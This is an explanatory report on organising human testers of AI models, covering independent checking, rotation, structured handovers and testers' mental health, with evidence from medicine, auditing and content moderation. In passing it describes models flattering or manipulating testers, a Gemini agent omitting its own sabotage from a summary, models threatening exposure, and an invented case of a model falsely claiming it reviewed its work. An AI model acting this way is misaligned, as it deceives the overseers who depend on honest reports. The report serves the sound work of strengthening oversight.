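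Two testers in the same conversation can both be manipulated by the same text from the model. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, where one cause defeats several safeguards at once. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and fragments cut all three of the plane's hydraulic systems. The designers had installed three in case one failed, but all of them ran through the part of the fuselage that the fragments hit.

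Two testers who share a screen see the same evidence in the same order, and each sees how the other reacts. Seniority can also influence what gets recorded, because a junior tester who found a reply evasive may not write that down after the head of the team has called it candid. If the testers are friends, one may find it awkward to report that the other has become fond of the model. Discussion before both have recorded their verdicts may do the most damage, since it can turn two opinions into one while the record still shows two people agreeing. Each tester should therefore write down a verdict, a confidence level and the supporting message numbers before they talk, and the lab should keep those originals even if a tester later changes their mind.

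A large team may also have no pairing at all. A red-teamer on a social media platform told Ren and colleagues that each member of his team of four monitored a different set of keywords. This lets the team monitor more keywords, but if one member misjudges a set, nobody else is looking at it.

Independent checking produces more false alarms as well as more detections. If each person wrongly flags 10% of honest conversations and either can raise an alarm, an independent pair will flag 19% of them, and a pair whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 will flag 14.5%. Someone has to investigate each false alarm, which takes time and may be unpleasant for a tester who did nothing wrong.

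### Second checkers in other fields

Breast screening allows a good comparison of independent and dependent checking, because two radiologists often read the same mammogram. Between July 2009 and July 2011, a programme in the south of the Netherlands alternated monthly between telling the second radiologist the first one's decision and withholding it. The two procedures covered 87,487 mammograms, and the programme referred every woman whose two radiologists disagreed.

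With independent readings, screening detected 83% of the cancers that came to light over the next two years, compared with 76% when the second radiologist knew the first decision. It also referred more women for further tests, 3.3% instead of 2.8%. For every 1,000 women, independent reading would find about 0.9 more cancers and recall 4.4 more women. The difference in cancers found was not statistically significant, so the exact benefit is uncertain. Both procedures used the same number of readers, though, which suggests that hiding the first decision from the second reader helped in itself. A second reader of transcripts may find it harder to stay independent, because transcripts can contain flattery that sways the reader and mammograms can't.

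Knowing that someone else is checking can also make people less careful. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which participants did several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated system. Those who shared the cross-checking with a partner found 25% fewer failures than those who did it alone, so the pairs did no better than one person. Feedback on individual performance restored the benefit of having a partner.

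In the earlier example, a drop of that size would make a pair worse than one person if the partners' errors were correlated enough. A tester who catches 70% of manipulations alone would catch 52.5% with a partner. If the partners' errors were independent, both would miss 22.6% of manipulations, modestly better than the 30% that one tester misses alone. With a correlation of 0.5, both would miss 35%. A lab can reduce the drop by occasionally giving second readers transcripts that contain a known manipulation and telling each reader privately how they did.

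The strictest two-person rules protect nuclear weapons and the most sensitive keys for encrypted communications. The US military requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to recognise a mistake or an unauthorised act by the other. The requirement that both people be competent transfers well to AI testing, because a partner who hasn't read the test plan can't tell when the tester departs from it. But these rules exist mainly to stop one person from acting secretly, and a partner can notice an unauthorised act much more easily than a change in the tester's opinion.

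Even rules this strict depend on people doing the checks. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several teams were supposed to inspect the missiles in turn, but they skipped the inspection or looked at only some of the missiles. Nobody realised the warheads were missing for about 36 hours. Watson and Sides note in *Check Mate*, a paper on human checking in high-hazard industries, that people remain confident in two-person and independent checks despite a lack of evidence for them.

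### Partners with different backgrounds

The plan for a designated staff would pair people of very different backgrounds, genders and ethnicities. The reasoning is sound, since two people who tend to make different mistakes are less likely to be wrong at the same time. It is less clear that background, gender or ethnicity predicts which mistakes a tester will make.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) provides some evidence from 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company. Mixed-gender teams recorded 7% more violations than all-male teams, but all-female teams recorded about as many as mixed ones, so the result doesn't show that the mixture itself helped. Auditors also told the researchers that female factory workers spoke more openly to female auditors, an advantage with no obvious equivalent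 when testing a chatbot.

A lab can pair testers whose differences suit the test. For a month-long study of emotional dependence, it could pair a tester who enjoys the model's company with one who finds the model irritating. A security engineer and a counsellor would probably notice different problems in the same transcript. Some Chinese companies seem to do something similar. One red-teamer told Ren and colleagues about recruiting particularly aggressive users and placing them among the professionals.

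Testers' comfort also matters when the material is sexual or violent. A woman in the same study said she felt slightly uncomfortable when male colleagues presented pornographic material for detection work, and that the atmosphere was much more normal when a woman presented it. Testers should have a say in who they are paired with for such work.

A lab can measure how much two testers' errors overlap instead of guessing from their CVs. Both testers could separately read the same 100 transcripts containing known manipulations. If each misses 30, they would both miss about 9 of the same transcripts if their errors were independent, and about 20 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. If they share 25 misses, pairing them adds little, even if their backgrounds are very different.

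### What familiarity costs

An auditor who returns to a factory has the advantage of knowing where the problems were last time, but may also look in the same places again or give managers the benefit of the doubt. Short and colleagues found that teams recorded 4% fewer violations when at least one member had audited the factory before, an average of 6.2 instead of 6.5, after accounting for factories' tendency to improve between audits. This was not a randomised trial, but the company mostly assigned auditors by language and availability, so it is unlikely that the difference arose from sending returning auditors to better factories.

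A 4% loss is small compared with the 8% fall in violations when the factory or its agent, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. The 4% is a net effect, so it already includes whatever the returning auditors gained from knowing the factory.

Inexperience seems to do more harm. Teams recorded more violations the longer their most experienced member had been at the company, though each further year added less. On the study's rounded coefficients, a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the company would record roughly a quarter more violations than a team of complete beginners. Training also helped, with seven extra courses adding about one recorded violation per audit. A lab that replaces an experienced tester with a novice could therefore lose much more than it gains from a new perspective, so the replacement should be an experienced tester who is new to the model.

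These results apply only loosely to model testing. Recorded violations are not necessarily accurate findings, and Short and colleagues cite earlier research in which new government inspectors tended to go by the book and report everything. Auditors also visit a factory only briefly, while a tester may talk to one model every day for a month. Familiarity could do much more harm in model testing, but nobody has measured it.

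Financial auditing has argued about rotation for decades. In the United States, the lead partner on a listed company's audit has to step down after five years. The European Union goes further and makes listed companies change their whole audit firm, normally after ten years, although countries can allow longer. The evidence on whether rotation improves audits is mixed:

- Research on American companies found that fraudulent accounts were more common in the first three years of an audit firm's engagement, when the auditors knew the client least. It did not find more fraud in long engagements.
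- Australian research on individual partners found that those who had served a client for many years were less likely to warn that a struggling company might fail.
- In China, where partners have to rotate, auditors made more corrections to company accounts in a partner's last year before a change and in the successor's first year.

The American result may partly reflect troubled companies changing auditors, so it doesn't prove that newcomers caused the problem. The Chinese result is the most useful for a lab because it suggests that people are more careful when they know a successor will soon examine their work. Banks require staff to take leave for a related reason. A lab could get some of this benefit by announcing every change of tester in advance.

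Changing one member of a pair at a time can keep knowledge of the test in the team, but a lab shouldn't assume that one newcomer removes the effect of familiarity. Short and colleagues counted a team as familiar if even one member had visited before, and did not report whether a single returning auditor did less harm than several.

### What structured handovers achieve

When a tester leaves mid-test, their replacement depends on the handover. Most research on handovers comes from hospitals, where doctors end their shifts while patients still need care. The best-studied method is I-PASS. Harvard Medical School lists its five elements as illness severity, patient summary, action list, situational awareness with contingency planning, and synthesis, in which the incoming doctor restates what they have heard.

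*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Landrigan and colleagues, 2014) compared 10,740 admissions before and after nine hospitals introduced I-PASS. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell by 30%. The spoken handover still took about two and a half minutes per patient. Harm that doctors could not have prevented stayed about the same, so healthier patients are unlikely to explain the improvement. However, the study had no control group, and errors fell significantly in only six of the nine hospitals. Healthcare Innovation (2022) describes a later programme in 32 hospitals where reported harm related to handovers fell by 47%, also in a before-and-after comparison.

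Randomised trials have been less encouraging. In *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward*, Tam, Nijjar and colleagues (2018) assigned 18 teams in a Vancouver hospital either to their usual practice or to a short training session with checklists and a fixed time and place for handovers. The trained teams handed over about a third more patients. Errors affected 4.8% of the patients they handed over and 4.1% in the other group, which was not a significant difference. With only 20 errors in total, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. In another trial, six Argentine paediatric intensive care units adopted I-PASS at randomly chosen times. Their handovers became more complete, but the rate of preventable harm was the same with and without the programme, at 60.4 events per 1,000 patient-days.

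The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Making Healthcare Safer IV* concludes with moderate certainty that I-PASS improves patient safety. NHS Scotland's *Handover communication* finds that structured handovers improve the quantity and quality of information, but that the evidence for an effect on outcomes such as mortality is not robust. It seems reasonable for an AI lab to expect more complete notes and to treat a reduction in errors of about a quarter as the optimistic end of the range.

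### How a handover can carry the model's framing

Hospital handover programmes mostly try to stop information from getting lost. In AI testing, a handover can also pass on too much interpretation. The outgoing tester may have accepted the model's account of its own behaviour, and the next tester will find that account more persuasive coming from a trusted colleague than from the model.

A few words in a triage note can affect how doctors investigate a patient's symptoms. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined 108,019 emergency department visits by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. A triage nurse recorded the reason for each visit before a doctor saw the patient, and 4.1% of these entries mentioned heart failure. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the researchers found that doctors tested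 for a blood clot in the lung in 8.8% of visits where the entry mentioned heart failure and in 13.4% of the others. When doctors did test, they took about 15 minutes longer if the entry mentioned heart failure. Yet about the same proportion of patients in both groups turned out to have a clot within 30 days.

The entry was accurate, since all these patients had heart failure, but it seems to have discouraged doctors from looking for anything else. The patients may also have told the doctors that their heart was the problem, so the entry may not have been the only cause. Ly and colleagues suggest giving doctors the signs and symptoms instead of a diagnosis. Similarly, a tester should write that a model agreed with 14 of 15 suggestions rather than call it "sycophantic but harmless".

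A good handover note separates three kinds of material: what the tester observed, with message numbers; what the model claimed, marked as a claim; and what the tester suspects but hasn't tested. The tester should record these suspicions because they can save the successor days of work, but they should go on a separate page that the successor opens only after reading the transcript and writing down a first impression. The tester should also write the note without the model's help. The Gemini agent described earlier left its own sabotage out of a summary, and a sycophantic model could write a flattering summary without intending to hide anything.

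Here is an invented note for a text conversation with a model that is keeping a company's accounts.

| Part of the note | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test and position | Does the model admit its own mistakes in a long bookkeeping task? Stopped after message 60 of 200. |
| Urgency | Routine. Stop and call the test lead if the model tries to contact anyone outside the test. |
| Observations | Message 22: it entered an invoice for £1,840 as £1,480. Message 31: I asked whether all the entries were right, and it answered yes. Message 44: I named the invoice, and it corrected the amount. Its wrong entries from messages 27 and 50 are still in the ledger. I haven't mentioned them. |
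| The model's claims | CLAIM, unchecked: it reviewed every entry before answering at message 31. CLAIM, unchecked: it can no longer read the start of the ledger. |
| Departures from the plan | I praised the correction at message 45. I skipped question 9 at message 47 because the conversation was going well. |
| Next steps | Check the system log for the review it claims to have done. Ask question 9. Don't mention the error from message 27 before question 12. |
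| If something changes | If it corrects an error unprompted, note the message number and continue with the plan. |
| Restatement | The incoming tester writes the position and next steps here in their own words. |
| Separate page, to open later | GUESS, untested: it may recheck only the entries that a user names. |

A careless tester might have condensed this to "honest when asked directly, but can't see the start of the ledger". That summary leaves out the false answer at message 31 and presents the model's unchecked excuse as fact. The next tester, if they believed it, might stop asking about early entries, where one of the remaining errors is.

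The outgoing tester should list where they departed from the plan. Otherwise, the successor will assume that any skipped question was skipped on purpose. Having the successor restate the handover helps both testers find misunderstandings, but the restatement should cover only the state of the test. If the outgoing tester also asks whether the successor agrees about the model, they will have discussed the verdict before recording it.

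The tester who takes over has to read the earlier conversation to continue it, so even a perfect handover note can't make them independent. The two testers therefore shouldn't act as second readers for each other. The second reader should be someone who has seen neither the note nor the tester's verdict.

### Where testers rotate to, and how often

Changing testers during a conversation lets it continue while reducing the hours each person spends in live testing. This suits long technical tests, where the model's behaviour depends more on the accumulated text than on who is typing. It works poorly for tests of attachment because a change in writing style may break the relationship the lab wants to observe.

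Changing testers often within a conversation takes a lot of time. If two testers alternate every hour, the 200-message test needs 13 handovers. Assuming each handover note takes ten minutes to write and ten to absorb, and the incoming tester reads the exchanges they missed at one a minute, the handovers take about seven and a half person-hours, on top of 13.3 hours of conversation. One change halfway through would take two hours. If a single tester can finish in four days within the limits on live hours, the lab may do better to keep that tester and use the time saved for a second reader.

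Moving testers between models interrupts attachment to any one model, and the testers keep their general skills. The lab loses their knowledge of how the old model behaves, so testers should move at the end of a testing phase where possible. Moving a tester to the next version of the same model may change very little, because the tester may recognise its manner and carry over their opinion of the old version.

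Testers get the fullest break by rotating out of live testing. For several weeks, a tester could write automated tests, design test plans or train new colleagues, all of which use what they have learned. Reading transcripts is a partial break at best, since models can persuade readers too. The plan for a designated staff bans transfers, which would rule out most of these assignments. The ban protects the company's systems, but testers would have to either stay in live contact with models or resign.

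No study establishes how long a tester should stay with one model. Judging by the four-week UK trial, even rotating testers weekly may be too slow to stop them from seeing a model as a friend, but rotating them every few days would leave nobody who understood the model. A lab can start by rotating testers at natural breaks in the test plan, then adjust the interval based on its logs.

| What the lab notices | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
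|---|---|---|
| Newcomers repeat attacks that are already in the log | Rotation is too fast | The notes are poor, or the newcomer is deliberately repeating a result |
| Promising leads pass through several handovers untested | Rotation is too fast | The test plan leaves no time for them |
| Successive testers copy the same untested explanation from note to note | Rotation is too fast for anyone to check it | The explanation is hard to test |
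| A newcomer quickly finds a serious problem that was there for weeks | Rotation is too slow | The newcomer has a skill that the predecessor lacked |
| Second readers keep overruling one tester in the same direction | Rotation is too slow | The tester and the readers interpret the criteria differently |
| A tester strongly resists leaving a particular model | Rotation is too slow | The tester is close to finishing an important piece of work |

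A rise in findings after a change of tester is harder to interpret. The newcomer may be seeing problems the predecessor had stopped noticing, or may be reporting trivial faults that an experienced tester would rightly ignore. To find out which, the lab can mix findings from the weeks before and after the change, remove the names and dates, and ask a second reader to rate how serious each one is. If the number of serious findings also rose, the previous tester probably stayed too long.

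## Protecting testers' mental health

Breaks, partners and rotation limit how much of the work each tester does, but some of it will still be upsetting. A tester who has spent an afternoon getting a model to describe the abuse of a child may keep thinking about it at home, even if the session ended on time. Most research on this kind of harm is about content moderators. There is good evidence that many moderators are distressed, but much weaker evidence about what helps them.

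### How the work causes harm

The most familiar cause of harm to testers' mental health is repeated exposure to disturbing material. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) note in *I've Seen Enough* that the standard American diagnostic manual accepts such exposure as a possible cause of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), whose symptoms include intrusive memories, avoidance of reminders and constant alertness. Exposure through pictures and videos counts only if it is work-related. Gauthier and colleagues cite a PTSD rate of about 4% among people who go through something potentially traumatic.

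Testers also help create the material. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this "interactional labor". A red-teamer plays a malicious person, imagines the harm that person could do with the model, records what the model produces and then starts again. Unlike a moderator, who only has to read a racist post to remove it, a red-teamer may have to write one. One content worker described reading white supremacist blogs to learn the language used there and bring it back to the team.

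Testing can cause guilt as well as fear. PTSD often involves a continuing sense of danger, which may ease as the person learns that the danger has passed. Learning this does little for someone with moral injury, who believes they did something wrong or failed to prevent it. A tester might feel this after writing a persuasive request for abuse material, or after reporting a serious flaw that the company then ignores. One red-teamer told Ren and colleagues that his team found a way to pause the sensors connected to an AI weather system, and that furious managers ordered the team to stop the attacks because the managers wanted the defending team to win.

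Pendse and colleagues support their argument with research on people who took part in violence. American veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for how much violence each had seen. Testers don't kill anyone, so a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment is a closer comparison. Participants gave a virtual woman electric shocks when she answered questions wrongly. They knew she was not real, but their bodies still showed signs of stress. These signs were weaker when she communicated only by text. The experiment measured stress during the session, so it doesn't show that pretending to hurt someone causes lasting harm.

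Secrecy can make the stress of testing harder to bear. For *Content Moderators' Strategies for Coping with the Stress of Moderating Content Online* (2023), Spence, Harrison and colleagues interviewed 11 people who moderated child abuse material. Non-disclosure agreements left some of them unsure what they could say about their work. Others kept quiet because they were afraid of upsetting their friends or because their friends did not want to hear about it. Relaxing the agreements would therefore solve only part of the problem.

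It is also unclear how much talking to friends and family helps. In one of Gauthier and colleagues' samples, moderators who had told fewer people about their job had worse symptoms of PTSD and depression. But *Content moderator coping strategies*, based on a different survey, found no relationship between distress and talking to people outside work. A lab can at least state in its agreements that testers may tell anyone how the work makes them feel, and may tell a doctor or therapist whatever is needed for treatment. Pendse and colleagues suggest that existing agreements may already let testers talk about their feelings, since those agreements mainly protect technical findings.

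### Evidence on AI testers

The most detailed study that includes AI testers is *AURA*, by Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024). They surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or tested AI systems, interviewed 22 and held workshops with 14. Only nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did any red-teaming.

The interviews and written answers describe guilt, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance. Zhang and colleagues also found that the better someone was at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. The survey showed milder problems. Respondents rated their sleep between fair and good on average, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. Sleep was worse among people who spent more hours a week with the material (a correlation of 0.36) and among those who worked longer without a break (0.43).

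Red-teamers in the survey typically spent 15 hours a week with harmful content, in 90-minute stretches, while most respondents overall spent 30 to 40 hours. The survey therefore provides little evidence about full-time testers. In the workshops, moral injury was among the three problems, out of 11, that participants were least likely to recognise. This is weak evidence that testers don't experience it, since only one of the 14 participants described themselves as an AI tester.

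Most of the companies in Ren and colleagues' study offered no formal psychological support. One interviewee said that staff had "to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". Some red-teamers felt they were adding to their colleagues' distress.

Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming study, which used 324 crowdworkers, gives a much more positive picture. When asked about their wellbeing, the crowdworkers said they generally felt good about the task. They had short conversations with the model and decided for themselves how to attack it. Anyone who disliked the work could stop accepting it, so they would be less likely to appear in the results. The crowdworkers were also answering questions from the company that paid them.

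Most people in *AURA* did such work as a regular job, and those who volunteered for interviews about wellbeing may have had more complaints than those who didn't. The two studies also measured different things, and a person can enjoy an hour of tricking a chatbot but feel uneasy about it after six months. Neither study followed professional testers through weeks of conversation with one model.

### What the moderator studies show

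*Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, a survey by Ruth Spence and colleagues, found that 34.6% of moderators were in the moderate-to-severe range for distress and 6.9% were in the healthy range. Pendse and colleagues misread this survey when they cite it as showing that 93.1% of 188 content moderators had moderate to severe distress. The 93.1% is everyone outside the healthy range, including the many people with low or mild distress.

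That survey was anonymous and spread through professional networks and social media, so distressed moderators may have been more likely to answer. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) repeated much of the survey at a single company, where 160 of about 200 moderators took part. Gauthier and colleagues studied one group of moderators in India, the Philippines, Mexico and Colombia, and another in the United States. They both surveyed and interviewed the American group, and compared it with technology workers who did not expect to see disturbing content.

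| Study | Participants | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* | 188 moderators | 34.6% with moderate-to-severe distress, 6.9% in the healthy range |
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 moderators at one company | 24.4% with moderate-to-severe distress, 24.4% in the healthy range |
| Gauthier and colleagues, international group | 166 moderators | 25.9% above the cut-off for probable PTSD, 48.5% above the one for depression |
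| Gauthier and colleagues, American group | 19 moderators and 26 technology workers | Five moderators above the PTSD cut-off on a questionnaire, but one diagnosed in an interview |

The last row shows why a lab shouldn't treat a high questionnaire score as a diagnosis. The interviewers still rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe than those of the technology workers (d = 1.50), and the moderators were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder. Both estimates are very imprecise because there were only 19 moderators. For a rough comparison with the two surveys of general distress, Spence and DeMarco cite a study in which 17.2% of students were in the moderate-to-severe range.

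The effect of the amount of exposure is less clear. In both of the surveys led by Spence, moderators who saw distressing content daily were more distressed than those who rarely saw it. But in the first survey, this relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work and guilt about taking breaks. In Gauthier and colleagues' international group, the number of hours a day spent with distressing content did not significantly predict PTSD or depression.

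Exposure limits may still be useful despite these results. If daily exposure causes people to withdraw from their colleagues, adjusting for support from colleagues hides part of the harm. Moderators who cope badly also tend to leave, so surveys of current staff miss them. But the results suggest that a tester with short hours and a hostile manager may still struggle.

A lab would do better to question its testers before a test starts and then track changes in the same people than to compare them with moderators in general. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) reports that only a few recent studies have tried to measure or improve reviewers' wellbeing and that researchers don't agree on what to measure, so the comparison would be difficult.

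### Changing what testers see and hear

Facebook lets its moderators blur images or turn them grey. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier trials of these tools, which had mixed results. In one, real moderators worked with normal images and then altered ones, for two weeks each. The 76 who switched to grey images reported more positive feelings afterwards, while the 37 who switched to blurred images reported fewer. Neither change affected negative feelings. Moderators found the blur frustrating.

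Letting people adjust how much an image is blurred may matter more than blurring it. In a trial with people acting as moderators, those who could adjust the blur with a slider felt more positive after the task than those who saw unblurred images, but those with a fixed blur did not. Lewitzka and colleagues also suggest that people may imagine something worse than the blurred picture shows.

Moderators say sound makes a video much more upsetting, and some mute the sound or shrink the picture. Testers of image, video and voice models could do the same by default and restore the full version only when the test requires it. The tools are inexpensive, but a lab has to train people to use them. In *AURA*, 24 of the 67 respondents could turn off video but never did.

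These tools do little for testers in text conversations, who have to read each reply to answer it. Prepared prompts may help more. One worker in *AURA* found a list of ready-made attacks reassuring because "I didn't come up with this". A lab could use such a list to open the most disturbing conversations, so testers only have to write the follow-up messages.

Some workers in *AURA* played Tetris after seeing something disturbing, and a 2018 British trial provides evidence that this can help. The trial involved 71 people in a hospital emergency department who had recently been in a road accident. Those who briefly recalled the accident and then played Tetris had 62% fewer intrusive memories over the next week than those who did a different simple task. The game may compete with the mental images while the memory is still forming, so it seems more useful after a disturbing video than after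 a conversation that left the tester feeling guilty.

### Leaving the character behind

Actors use de-roling to separate themselves from a character after a performance. Pendse and colleagues cite actors who had nightmares about their characters' traumas, or who developed symptoms like those of the patients they had played for medical students. These are individual cases, and there seem to be no trials of de-roling with AI testers. But de-roling takes only a few minutes and is unlikely to do harm.

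Pendse and colleagues suggest using a separate computer profile, alias and chat application for testing. Testers can also think of the character as another person who works alongside them. After the session, the tester might log out of the character's account, write one sentence about how they differ from the character, then do something ordinary in another room. For a similar reason, one moderator interviewed by Spence and colleagues stopped work half an hour before going home.

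De-roling is also useful when the character is harmless. Someone who has played a lonely widower for three weeks will have received many sympathetic replies from the model, all addressed to an invented person. Remembering this may make it easier for the tester to stop dwelling on them after work.

After de-roling, actors often discuss how the role felt, which they call debriefing. Labs should not confuse this with psychological debriefing, a formal session soon after a traumatic event in which a counsellor asks people to describe what happened and how they reacted. In 2002, Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed 15 trials of single-session debriefing and found that it did not prevent PTSD or reduce distress. In one trial, people who had been debriefed were more likely to have PTSD a year later. The reviewers concluded that compulsory debriefing of trauma victims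 should stop. British clinical guidelines also advise against it.

Most of these trials studied people after a single frightening event, such as a car crash or a serious burn, so they are less informative about staff who see upsetting material every week. They also aren't evidence against voluntary conversations with colleagues. But a lab has no good reason to make every tester relive a bad session with a counsellor that evening. It can let the tester stop work, offer practical help and check with them within a month to see whether the symptoms have passed. If they haven't, the tester may need treatment such as trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy, which has much stronger evidence.

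### Colleagues and counsellors

More than 80% of the moderators in *Content moderator coping strategies* talked to colleagues about difficult material. They had lower distress, fewer symptoms of secondary trauma and better wellbeing than those who did not. About two-thirds used the wellbeing services at work, but they were no less distressed than those who did not. Spence and DeMarco found similar results, except that people who used their company's services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma.

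This does not show that counselling fails, because the people who seek it are likely to be worse off to begin with. Suppose 50 moderators have a distress score of 20, another 50 have a score of 10, and counselling lowers anyone's score by 6. If 40 of the more distressed moderators and 10 of the less distressed ones use it, their average falls from 18 to 12, which is also the average for everyone else. A survey would then find no difference between the two groups, even though counselling had helped everyone who used it.

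The opposite problem could exaggerate the benefit of talking to colleagues. Very distressed people often withdraw, so some moderators may be silent because they feel bad. Both surveys questioned people only once, so neither can show whether the distress or the silence came first.

Support between colleagues is still worth encouraging. The moderators Spence and colleagues interviewed valued their co-workers because those co-workers understood the material and did not need protecting from it. In one team, people could ask someone else to take over an image they found especially hard. Pendse and colleagues propose paying current and former testers to act as peer supporters. Without payment, the most sympathetic person on the team ends up with a second, unpaid job. Peer supporters should also work on different models from the people they help, so that they don't share their attachment or fear.

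Counsellors need to be independent as well as available. About a fifth of the moderators in the first survey doubted that their wellbeing service was confidential, as did nearly a third in the second. In both surveys, the moderators with doubts were more distressed. The doubts may not have caused the distress, since distress can make people more suspicious. But a tester who expects a manager to hear about a counselling session will probably say less in it. The lab can pay an outside provider for a fixed number of hours without receiving any names. Testers should know beforehand about any legal exceptions to confidentiality, such as an immediate danger to someone's life.

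The interviewed moderators also wanted therapists who knew the work, and some held back details because they thought hearing them would traumatise an inexperienced therapist. They preferred compulsory individual sessions, which spare people the embarrassment of asking. A reasonable compromise is to book every tester a regular appointment during paid hours and let them decide what to discuss, including problems outside work, and whether to leave after five minutes. One person in *AURA* called the sessions a waste because they could not bring up such problems.

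A wellbeing service designed for the job may help more than a general one. At Spence and DeMarco's company, half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved. The researchers had not expected this, and suggest that the company's specialised service for moderators might explain it. The new job may also have been better in other ways.

### Training, variety and feedback

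Some employers teach staff to cope with disturbing work before they become distressed. TaskUs, an outsourcing company, gave content moderators paid time for sessions on skills such as calming the nervous system. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) followed 311 of these moderators in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*. Their average score for secondary trauma, on a scale from 10 to 50, was 21.1 in the first three months of employment and 21.2 after about 14 months. Burnout and resilience got slightly worse.

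The stable score is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether the score would have risen without the training. The researchers worked for TaskUs, which screened moderators psychologically before hiring them. Only 131 people completed the last survey. The published averages imply that they started with a trauma score of 20.2, compared with about 21.8 for the 180 who did not complete it. Some of the 180 had not worked at TaskUs long enough to take the last survey, but others may have left because they were struggling.

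Gauthier and colleagues recommend teaching people to question harsh thoughts about themselves, such as "I am a failure". Such thoughts strongly predicted PTSD and depression symptoms in both of their groups, and still did three months later in the American group. But these thoughts are also a common feature of depression, so the prediction is weak evidence that training would help. A tester who feels guilty about a real failure by the lab also needs the lab to fix that failure.

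Another common recommendation is to vary people's work. Pendse and colleagues borrow it from advice to social workers, whose employers try not to give anyone a caseload of entirely similar traumas. The idea is plausible but has little direct evidence in testing or moderation. A lab can alternate topics without interrupting a long test, so that someone who tests for suicide risk in the morning tests for bookkeeping errors in the afternoon.

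Somewhat better evidence supports telling testers what their work changed. In the first of the surveys led by Spence, moderators who received feedback about how their work helped users had lower distress and fewer symptoms of secondary trauma. Interviewed moderators said that news of a rescued child or an arrest helped them stay in the job, though most never received such news. The survey correlation may arise partly because better employers probably give more feedback and also treat people better in other ways.

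A lab can give this feedback more easily than a social media company can, because the lab knows which findings led to new safeguards. It should also tell testers which findings it rejected and why. Otherwise, someone who spent a week eliciting instructions for self-harm will wonder whether the lab read the report. Contractors should get the same feedback, even if their contract has ended.

### When the distress is about the model

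Most counselling services for moderators assume that the harm comes from the material they view. These services may not be prepared for a tester who misses a model, fears it or feels responsible for it. The tester may be embarrassed to mention these feelings, and will probably not mention them again if the counsellor laughs or immediately suspects a delusion.

**Attachment.** In the four-week UK trial described earlier, sadness about ending conversations rose mainly in the final week. A lab should therefore tell testers from the start when a test will end, and offer them counselling appointments shortly before and a few weeks after that date. It is more useful for the counsellor to discuss what the conversations provided, such as patience or praise, and where else the tester might find it, than to persuade the tester that the affection was foolish.

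A tester may become afraid when a model mentions a private email or threatens to expose someone. Reassurance from a counsellor is of limited use here, because the tester needs to know whether the threat is real. An engineer who can check what the model had access to should give an answer the same day. Learning that the threat was empty may end most of the fear, but if it was real, the lab has a security problem.

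Some testers will come to think that they have hurt the model, or that their notes will lead to its destruction. A counsellor can't settle whether a model suffers, and shouldn't pretend to. The lab can name someone who handles concerns about model welfare, explain what will happen to the notes, and let the tester move to another test without a penalty. These steps give the tester an alternative to secretly going easy on the model. If the tester has already gone easy on it, the lab also has to review the findings.

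Undercover police officers have a similar combination of problems. They play a character for months, can't discuss the work, and spend their days deceiving people they may come to like. The FBI has psychologists assess its undercover staff before an assignment, at intervals during it and afterwards. These assessments don't depend on officers recognising a problem or asking for help, which is important because an officer who has grown fond of a target may feel well.

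Mark Kennedy, a British police officer, spent seven years undercover among environmental activists. He had sexual relationships with women who did not know his real identity, and the case is best known for the harm this did to them. After activists exposed him in 2010, he expressed sympathy for their cause. He later sued the police, partly for failing to prevent him from falling in love with one of the women. He had a financial motive to say this, but his account illustrates why a police force shouldn't wait for an officer to report an attachment.

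The evidence that scheduled assessments work is limited to professional experience and cases like this one. No published trial seems to have compared undercover officers who received them with officers who did not. AI testers use their own names and go home every evening, so most face much less strain than undercover officers. For a long test, a half-hour conversation each month would probably be enough, with an extra one after any model output that contains a threat or a declaration of love.

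Standard questions about sleep and mood would miss a tester who is happily attached to the model. An assessor could also ask whether the tester would mind if the lab replaced the model, or whether they have told it anything they haven't told a friend. Nobody has validated these questions, so the answers should start a conversation and not decide a tester's future. In the United States, legal limits on medical questions to employees also apply, so the lab should get legal advice before making an assessment compulsory.

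The assessor should not also be the tester's counsellor. An assessor advises the employer on whether a tester should continue, which gives the tester a reason to hide problems. An employer can provide both if the assessor reports only whether the tester should continue, take a break or stop, and the counsellor reports nothing to the employer. Testers need to know before each appointment whether they are seeing the assessor or the counsellor.

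### What companies provide and what contractors receive

Large developers acknowledge the risk in general terms. OpenAI mentions mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent in its description of its work with outside red-teamers, as Pendse and colleagues note. Microsoft's red team has written that its members need mental health resources and ways to disengage from disturbing work. At a hacking conference in 2024, four red-teamers from Meta asked the audience to "be kind to your red teams!" These brief statements don't establish what support any individual tester receives.

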